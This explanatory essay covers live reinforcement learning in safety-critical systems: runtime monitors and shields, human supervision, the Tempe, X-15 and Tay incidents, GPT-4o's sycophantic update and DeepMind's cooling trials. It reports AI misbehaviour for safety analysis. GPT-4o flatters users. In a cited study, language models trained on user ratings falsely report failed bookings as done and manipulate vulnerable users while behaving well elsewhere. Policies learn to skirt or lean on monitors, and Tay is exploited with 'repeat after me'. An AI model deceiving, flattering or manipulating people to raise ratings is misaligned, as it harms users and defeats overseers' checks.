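Online reinforcement learning has appeared where mistakes do little harm. Lyft uses it to match drivers with riders, and Cursor uses it to retrain its coding model on users' responses several times a day. Neither company needed a regulator's approval for its updates, but Waymo didn't need federal approval for its updates either. The clearest difference is that a driving error can kill someone, while a bad match wastes a few minutes. This fits the view that engineers respond to the possible harm and the difficulty of testing, and that regulators mostly follow.

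This argument has two limits. Waymo does not need federal approval, but it faces recalls, lawsuits and the loss of state permits if its cars drive badly, and fear of those consequences could make it as cautious as an approval rule would. A company may also freeze a policy for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the size of the models it uses in training or the difficulty of learning from noisy prices.

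The FDA has opened a route that a live-learning medical device could use. If makers had been waiting only for permission, some should have applied by now. Apparently no such device has been authorised, which suggests that makers cannot yet write a convincing plan or see little profit in one. This evidence is not conclusive, because the public rarely learns of applications that the FDA turned down or discouraged.

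Regulation most plausibly has an effect of its own in aviation. A company with a sound method for assuring a system that keeps learning in operation could not currently use it in a certified European system. In the United States, the company would face years of uncertainty, and the FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps AI products off the market. The limits may also outlast the reasons for them. The FAA gives learning systems a low priority partly because nobody knows how to assure them, and manufacturers have little reason to pay for the research needed to learn how while there is no route to approval.

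## Safety monitors and human approval

Nobody yet knows how to assure a policy that keeps changing in service, but that might not matter if another part of the system could stop the policy from doing harm. Engineers safeguard learned policies in two ways, with a runtime monitor and with a person who approves the policy's actions or can take over from it.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

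The classic design for a runtime monitor, called Simplex, combines a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A switching rule determines which of them is in charge. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the rule with a rover whose simple controller only brakes as hard as it can. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs this distance to stop:

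d = v² / 2a

Suppose the rover is moving at 4 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. The monitor checks it every half second, during which the rover can travel 2 metres. If an obstacle is 7 metres ahead, the capable controller can hold the rover's speed until the next check, because 5 metres will still be left. If the obstacle is 5 metres ahead, holding speed would leave only 3 metres, so the simple controller takes over and brakes.

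The proof of safety covers only the brakes and the switching rule, so the capable controller could be a neural network that changes after every decision and the rover would still stop in time. The simple controller doesn't have to be able to finish the job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating them in service, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

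In the traditional version, the simple controller stays in charge after it takes over. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the network, which they retrain while the simple controller runs the machine. At each step, software simulates the network's proposed action and penalises it if the simple controller could not have recovered from it. This lets the network learn in service without the machine carrying out those unrecoverable actions.

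### Removing moves that could lead to a crash

Shielding applies the same idea to a list of possible actions. Engineers specify the forbidden states and build a model of how each action changes the state. An algorithm then works backwards from the forbidden states to find the actions that could lead to them. The shield can remove those actions before the policy selects one, or replace a dangerous action afterwards.

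*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. In a simplified version, columns 1 to 5 run west to east and rows A to C run south to north. Buildings fill cells 5A and 5B, and row C is clear. The drone moves one cell north or east at a time, but wind may push it diagonally north-east instead.

| Drone's cell | Flying north leads to | Flying east leads to | Allowed moves |
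|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B or 5B (building) | 5A or 5B (both buildings) | None |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B (building) or 5C | North |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | North |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | Both |
| 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | Both |

The algorithm first looks for cells where every move could hit a building. It finds 4A and marks it as dangerous. It then repeats the search, treating 4A like a building, and finds no more. The shield therefore forbids flying east from 3A, even though the crash would come one move later. As long as the drone starts in a safe cell, it can learn by trial and error without hitting a building.

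In one of the article's simulations, a drone learned to deliver packages while a second drone got in its way. The shield was designed to prevent collisions even if the second drone tried to cause one. The shielded learner never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded learner needed.

Guarding against every possible gust can rule out too much. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the drone could still keep its total chance of crashing below a set limit afterwards. Suppose the wind diverts 5% of moves. Flying east from 3A takes the drone to 4A 95% of the time, and its best move from there, north, has a 5% chance of hitting a building. The risk of flying east is therefore

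0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

A shield with a 5% limit allows the move, but one with a 3% limit blocks it. In a test with wind, learners with either shield learned faster and earned more reward than learners with no shield or with one that allowed no risk.

Such a shield can fail to keep the total risk within the limit. In another of the article's examples, an agent makes four decisions, and its total risk must not exceed 10%. Each time, it can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could take only safe actions from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times has about a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

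A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes blocking a policy that was within it. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of crashing, and a drone is equally likely to be sent down either of two streets. Each street has one move that always causes a crash. A policy that makes the fatal move in only one street crashes half the time, which meets the limit, but a policy that makes it in both always crashes. The shield sees the drone in one street and cannot check what the policy would have done in the other. To enforce the limit, it has to block the fatal move in at least one street, which interferes with a policy that would have made it only there.

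### What the guarantee assumes

A monitor's guarantee holds only if its model of the world is right. A shield can keep a drone out of cells marked as buildings, but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. Models estimated from data also contain statistical errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for these errors by guarding against a range of possible models, which gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence. Another approach is to keep improving the model as the learner explores. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, and in most of its test environments the shield allowed about as many safety violations as one that had the true model from the start. But the shield then changes in service, so engineers have to assure a second learning component.

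Engineers must also be able to define the harm as a forbidden state. That is easy for a collision but much harder for driving that frightens cyclists. A monitor that checked only for collisions would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because none of the violations in the 2025 recall involved a collision.

Finally, the monitor needs a safe fallback. A rover can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aeroplane cannot stop at all. Proving that a fallback more complicated than stopping is safe can be as hard as the original problem. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions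 within groups of F-16 aircraft.

### The case for live learning behind a monitor

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should often worry less about making an AI controller safe and more about using it safely. Nuclear power plants have trip systems that shut down the reactor in an emergency, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. If engineers add a learning controller and show that it cannot interfere with the trip system, the plant remains as safe as before. A bad policy might cause needless shutdowns, but that is a reliability problem. To limit these shutdowns, Winther and Fredriksen would add a monitor that returns control to the old software when the learning controller performs badly. They consider it obvious that reinforcement learning can be used in service under this arrangement.

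Many systems have no separate trip system, so safety depends on the monitor and the old controller. Engineers must show that the monitor will hand over control in time, that the old controller can avoid an unsafe state from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen's main question is how fast the process can change. A large tank that takes ten minutes to overheat leaves plenty of time to switch controllers, while a car drifting towards oncoming traffic may leave less than a second.

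*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, tested on a real four-legged robot. A policy trained beforehand keeps learning on the robot. When the robot approaches the edge of its safe range, a verified controller based on a physical model takes over for a set period. The system also replaces unsafe actions in the policy's training data with the verified controller's actions, so the policy learns from the correction. The policy and the verified controller run in parallel, because a delay in starting the controller could let the robot fall.

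This is good evidence that live learning behind a monitor can work on a fast physical machine. But a robot's balance is unusually easy to monitor because engineers can measure its posture and speed and use the laws of motion to predict most of what happens next. They have no comparable model for predicting what a pedestrian will do.

### Learning up to the limit

Even a working monitor affects what a policy learns. Suppose a monitor keeps a car at least one metre from cyclists, and the car's reward favours short journeys. The policy may learn to pass every cyclist at 1.05 metres, which the monitor allows. If the policy were trained in a simulator, the developer would have a chance to notice this habit before release, but a policy that learns online could pick it up afterwards.

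Experiments suggest that this can happen but is not inevitable. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance simulated machines, including a drone, while sending them as few commands as possible. A monitor took over if it predicted that the machine would leave its safe range. When the reward for sending fewer commands was high, one learning algorithm exceeded safe limits and the monitor intervened repeatedly, even though the policy lost 100 points each time. A second algorithm, given the same rewards, ended up with policies that never triggered the monitor.

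A policy can also come to depend on its monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on simulated tasks, some with a monitor and some without. In one set of trials, agents docked a spacecraft in two dimensions successfully 92% of the time with the monitor on and 34% with it off. Penalising agents for triggering the monitor narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73% and 46%. In a simpler balancing task, the agents did equally well with the monitor on or off.

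The way a system learns from blocked actions affects whether it keeps proposing them. Phan and colleagues trained some policies by replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and learning from the replacement. In tests on a simulated pendulum, these policies still proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while policies trained with a penalty for the original proposal never did.

A policy that relies on its monitor is still safe while the monitor works, but the system has lost a layer of protection. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the policy proposes one such action a day, one gets through about every three years. If the policy comes to rely on the monitor and proposes 100 a day, one gets through about every ten days. Engineers who allow live learning therefore need to track how often the monitor intervenes, and a rising rate is a reason to stop learning.

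### Three kinds of human approval

People can approve each action, supervise the system and intervene when necessary, or approve each new version before release. These arrangements fail in different ways, so a company's claim of "human oversight" is little evidence of safety unless the company specifies which one it means.

Approving each action works only for slow decisions. The doctors in the Chinese insulin trial could consider every dose before the patient received it, but a car that makes ten decisions a second would need 36,000 approvals an hour. Approval also depends on the person being right. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

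People who approve releases have more time and can look at thousands of test results together. They can still miss a fault, as with Waymo's school-bus release. A system that learns continuously also has no finished version for them to approve. If a company released a version every five hours, the people approving them might soon approve whatever passed the automatic tests.

Supervision is the only one of the three safeguards that can keep up with a car whose policy changes as it drives. But it relies on a person noticing a rare failure in time, which people are bad at.

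### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee was behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

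The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to act. The software did not warn the operator when this delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she kept it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, the company had begun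 replacing its two-person crews with single operators. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

The car, a Volvo XC90, also had a simple runtime monitor, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system disabled it whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

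The Tempe crash is therefore evidence for using an independent monitor rather than relying on a human supervisor alone. It does not bear directly on live learning, because every Volvo of that model in Uber's test fleet ran the same software version.

### Supervising a system that improves

The NTSB treated the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. She had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Researchers have also found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so supervisors tend to pay less attention as a system improves.

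Lapses in a supervisor's attention are a particular problem for live learning. A system that has just started learning makes frequent mistakes, which keep its supervisor alert. As it improves, the supervisor has less to do and is likely to pay less attention, but the system is still changing and may still be exploring. Its behavior last month may also mislead the supervisor about what it will do today.

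When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee in each car, installed cameras that sent an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These measures would also help with a learning car, but they would not protect what it learned if its reward came from the supervisor. In Wayve's 2018 experiment, where the reward was distance driven without an intervention, a safety driver watching a phone would have let the car earn as much reward for driving dangerously as for driving safely.

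## Incidents in which systems adapted to use

Very few well-documented failures involve a system that was adapting to its use, and none is a pure case of live learning. The best-known case in aviation is the fatal crash in 1967 of an aircraft whose controller adjusted only one number for each axis of rotation. The closest case to live learning is a 2025 chatbot update that OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings.

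### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It reached 354,200 feet and flew at more than six times the speed of sound. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect near the edge of space.

One of the three X-15s had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain. The gain determined how far the tail surfaces moved to correct an unwanted rotation. For example, a rotation of 4 degrees per second would move them by 2 degrees at a gain of 0.5, but by only 0.4 degrees at a gain of 0.1.

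NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gain without measuring airspeed or altitude. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. In denser air, the controls oscillated at a lower gain, so the MH-96 reduced it.

The MH-96 used adaptive control, like the self-tuning thermostat. It had no reward and did not try different actions to compare their results, but it did find the limit of stability by approaching it, which is a little like exploration.

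Its weakness was that other things could affect the oscillation it measured. According to Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements often contained vibrations at the same frequency, which made the gain fall too low. Very large commands could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, and then the gain rose too high.

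The MH-96 still had a good record for an experimental system, with two persistent failures in 65 flights. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controls of the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and better in thin air and on re-entry.

### The crash of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew an X-15 on its 65th flight. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc one minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft. The arcing put electrical noise into the X-15's systems for nearly three minutes.

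The noise drove the MH-96's gain down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the designers had also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for its tail. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the rockets switched on when the gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no light in the cockpit warned Adams of this.

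The aircraft began to drift off its heading. Adams switched to manual control of the rockets, but he apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft further from its course. At 240,000 feet it was flying sideways and went into a spin. Ground control had told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

The spin stopped at about 120,000 feet. By then the gain had risen to its maximum, because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that would normally have lowered it. As the aircraft dived into denser air, its tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed, taking about three-quarters of a second each way. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the swinging began, and he died.

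Barshi and colleagues conclude that the experiment's motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude, set off the accident. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the problem. Ground staff had been receiving erratic data since the first minute, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had called it off. Adams had also apparently forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But the MH-96 produced that oscillation, which destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh similarly write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", even though other factors contributed.

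The MH-96 failed twice on this flight, first by setting its gain too low and then by setting it too high. Both times it was working as designed, but it relied on a measurement that no longer reflected air density. A system that learns during deployment has the same weakness if its reward is corrupted, and it can change far more than the three numbers the MH-96 adjusted.

The MH-96 was also easier to analyse because it had so few numbers. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later review of the crash, explained the oscillation with a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century. He told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation.

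*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the crash, which was then still the only one to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Despite the accident, NASA later chose an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. In 2013 it tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. The adaptive part adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller rather than replacing it.

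### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006 NASA let neural networks learn during flight on a modified F-15, as part of an effort to help pilots land damaged aircraft. The networks compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and changed their weights to reduce the difference. They always had a target to match, so they needed no reward or exploration, which makes them closer to adaptive control than to reinforcement learning. But they could adjust more parameters than the MH-96. A simplified diagram in *F-15 IFCS*, by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, shows seven adjustable weights for pitch alone.

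In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the restrictions on the networks. The networks ran on a separate computer and could only add corrections to a conventional controller's commands. Engineers capped the size of the weights and made the networks ignore small errors so that they would not adapt constantly.

A runtime monitor called a floating limiter checked each correction. It allowed any change within a narrow window that could move slowly, so the network could gradually reach the large, steady correction a damaged aircraft might need. If the correction jumped to the edge of the window, the monitor slowed it down, and if it stayed there, the monitor switched the experimental system off. The monitor also switched the system off at once if a correction went beyond a fixed outer limit.

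The team also restricted the test flights. It abandoned plans for supersonic tests and evaluated the networks' effect on handling at only one combination of speed and altitude. It simulated damage in software, for example by freezing one half of the tail, and pilots could return to the normal controls at any time.

When the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, one pilot found that the networks restored its normal handling in formation flight. The other found that they helped with some tasks and made others worse. With half of the tail frozen, both pilots reported a greater tendency to oscillate with the networks on while following a target aircraft in a turn. On a scale where higher numbers are worse, one pilot's rating rose from 2 to 3, and the other's rating for pitch rose from 2 to 5.

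These oscillations occur when a pilot and an aircraft keep overcorrecting for each other. The frozen tail made the aircraft roll when the pilots tried to raise or lower the nose, and they unconsciously moved the stick sideways to compensate while the networks were correcting for the same fault. Bosworth attributes the problem to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. This problem would not have arisen while training a network on recorded flights, because the pilots in a recording cannot respond to the network.

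Bomben and colleagues also found that ordinary abrupt commands tended to push the networks towards high gains, which can cause the kind of oscillation that destroyed the X-15. Getting good performance took a lot of tuning in a simulator, which they admit "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The flights showed that a neural network can learn safely in the air within tight limits, but provided only modest evidence that such learning is worthwhile.

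### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It soon posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. People often cite Tay as proof of what happens when a system learns from the public.

Microsoft encouraged that reading. Before the launch, its researcher Kati London said "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets", according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Afterwards, the company said in a statement that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

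But some of Tay's worst messages involved no learning. IFLScience reported that Tay repeated whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". Groups of users organised to exploit this. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, argued that the real failure was poor software testing. A tester who tried the phrase with an offensive sentence would have found the problem.

Other offensive messages were not simple repetition, and their cause is less clear. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and said that it would record conversations to tailor Tay's replies to each person. Tay could have picked up a slur from the training data, from a stored conversation or from an update to its parameters after the launch. Only the last would mean that the underlying model was learning after deployment. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to establish which happened,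 and nothing suggests that Tay was trained on a reward.

Tay is therefore weak evidence about live reinforcement learning, but better evidence that some members of the public will deliberately feed a system bad data. A rival might similarly train a trading program to predict a profit that isn't there.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

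OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. For this one it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

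An invented example shows how a change in the balance can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward, the candid reply wins:

candid: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9

flattering: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5

If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.0 to 5.6. Each signal's score for each reply is unchanged, so a developer who checked the signals separately would find nothing new.

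Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users and then checked whether users were pleased, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the trial. Any company that uses customer satisfaction as both a reward and a condition of release would have the same problem.

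The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept a fixed copy of that version and knew it to be better.

This update was gated, but it shared the main feature of live learning because part of the reward came from how real users had responded to ChatGPT. It was closer to Cursor's frequent retraining than to Lyft's continuous learning. Releasing more often would not have helped unless the tests had also changed, because each new version would have learned from the same kind of ratings.

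### When a system influences its scorers

A chatbot can influence the people who rate it, whereas a braking controller gets its feedback from physical measurements, such as the distance between a car and a wall. The chatbot can raise its ratings at people's expense by learning what they already like, including flattery, or by changing what they believe or want so that they give better ratings later. The GPT-4o update is evidence of the first. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, but this does not show that the model had learned to change its users.

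Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the problem a few months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model helped users book travel and other services, and it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through because this could earn a better rating. In another, it talked to users about their personal problems and learned to encourage harmful habits in those who wanted encouragement.

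The most worrying result came from a simulated population in which only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). The average rating would also barely reflect how the model treated them.

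The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit vulnerable users if they exist. It doesn't show how common such users are or how real ones would respond, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. The models were also small, even for 2024. The GPT-4o update later confirmed the milder part of the finding, that real users' ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

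Some systems that learn from people have this problem less than others. Oralytics, the toothbrushing study, took its reward from sensors in the brush instead of asking participants whether they liked the messages. A message could still annoy someone into brushing less, but flattery alone could not produce a high reward. Measuring what people do does not fully protect a system, however, since Cursor does this and has still reported cases of reward hacking.

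### What so few accidents can prove

The X-15 programme allows a rare comparison between an adaptive controller and a fixed one. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96, and the programme's only fatal crash was on one of those 65. If the type of controller had made no difference, a single fatal crash would still have had a 65 in 199 chance, or about one in three, of happening on an MH-96 flight, so the crash count alone can't show that the MH-96 was more dangerous. The evidence against it comes from the flight recordings, which show the controller's gain as the aircraft broke up.

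Cars, hospitals and airlines provide even less to compare, because hardly any of their systems learn in service. Suppose that one automated system in 1,000 were a live learner, and that live learners had ten times as many accidents as the rest. They would still account for only about 1% of all accidents:

10 / (10 + 999) ≈ 1%

Safety-critical industries avoid live learning, so a list of the 50 most famous accidents would probably include none that it caused. The lack of such a disaster is therefore no evidence that live learning is safe. Accidents such as Knight Capital's losses and the Tempe crash are not evidence that it is dangerous either, because they involved no learning in service.

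The record also depends on who investigates. Government investigators publish detailed reports on fatal crashes, but most of what is known about Tay and GPT-4o comes from the companies that built them. OpenAI explained its mistake in some detail within a week, while Microsoft did not make clear whether Tay's model had changed. A system that causes many small harms, such as giving slightly worse advice to millions of people, may never appear on a list of incidents.

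A single well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible. The X-15 crash shows that an adaptive system can make a dangerous adjustment while working as designed, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model trained on users' approval can pass its tests and still be worse for users. Researchers can't estimate how often either happens because nobody publishes how many adaptive systems are in service or how long each has run without trouble.

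## Where live reinforcement learning does run

Live learning is used in a few places, including Lyft's matching algorithm, the phone-health trials, and systems that cool large buildings or write software. Reinforcement learning also controls equipment in at least two chemical plants, but those policies seem to have been trained before they took control.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that was controlling the cooling directly by August 2018.

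Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards combinations that it cannot assess confidently or that would break the operators' safety limits, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a second set of limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, and operators can return to the older rule-based controls at any time. Google also kept the AI to a narrow range of settings, even though this reduced the energy savings.

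Savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. However, they compared the system with the data centres' past performance, not with another controller running at the same time, so other changes may explain part of the gain.

Sources also disagree about whether Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it, because the controller may have used predictive control, which forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. But the team behind Google's later building trials, which did use reinforcement learning, describes its core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. This is fairly good evidence that the data-centre system used reinforcement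 learning too, though it doesn't show how often Google retrained that system or whether the system explored.

### A campus and a shopping centre

The building trials are the clearest case of live learning on physical equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a building controls supplier. One covered the cooling of several buildings on a university campus, and the other covered a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

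Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The controller first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on measurements, such as water temperature, that were subject to 24 further limits. The controller treated a prediction as less certain the more the networks disagreed.

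Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict 44.3°F on average. The controller adds the standard deviation of their predictions to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, the total is 44.8°F and the combination passes. If it is 1 degree, the total is 45.3°F and the controller rejects the combination.

The controller explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, and only among combinations that had passed both sets of limits. Suppose option A is predicted to use 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10, and option B 505 kW with a standard deviation of 30. In an ordinary decision, the controller adds the standard deviation to each prediction, giving 510 and 535, and chooses A. In an exploratory decision, it subtracts the standard deviation, giving 490 and 475, so it is more likely to choose B, which might use less power than predicted.

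The team retrained the networks every day. It decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by using a few dozen tests of cause and effect. For example, when a building needs little cooling, running one chiller should use less power than running two, and a model that predicted otherwise would score lower. On the four-step scale, this is rapid retraining with a test before release.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and recorded data was a poor substitute. The old rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout the logs, so the first networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather instead of from the settings. Their predictions were accurate on the logs but useless for choosing settings. Part of the solution was to train only on data from periods when the AI was in control. The team had about ten times as much data from the old controller,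 but it lacked the variation that the AI's exploration had supplied.

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the AI and the old controller, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. It stayed within most of the measurement limits about as often as the old controller. The savings grew during the trials, but Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed to the growth, along with learning.

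### Conflicting limits and drifting sensors

The limits were hard to write down. Building managers could recognise unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted settings. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The team had to work through these problems with Trane one at a time.

Switching a chiller off was especially difficult because a chiller could not change state more than once every two hours, while the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the learning system. They also excluded the chillers' rotation order, whose effects lasted for weeks, leaving the system with decisions whose results appeared quickly.

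Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, whose reading had to stay at or below 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which it was if the shared sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the managers wanted, and the controller could not detect the error. The X-15's adaptive controller depended on a misleading measurement in a similar way, but here the worst likely result was that some rooms would be uncomfortably warm.

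The safeguards were simple. A building operator had to flip a switch before the AI could take control. Control returned to the old rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a set amount or found no permitted settings, and staff at either company could turn it off. Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it.

More than three years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. The trials saved energy without serious trouble, so danger is probably not the main reason for the lack of wider use. Luo and colleagues expected that large-scale use would depend on greatly reducing the engineering and modelling needed for each new building. A building owner who saves 10% on cooling may not recover the cost of months of specialist work.

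### Yokogawa's chemical plants

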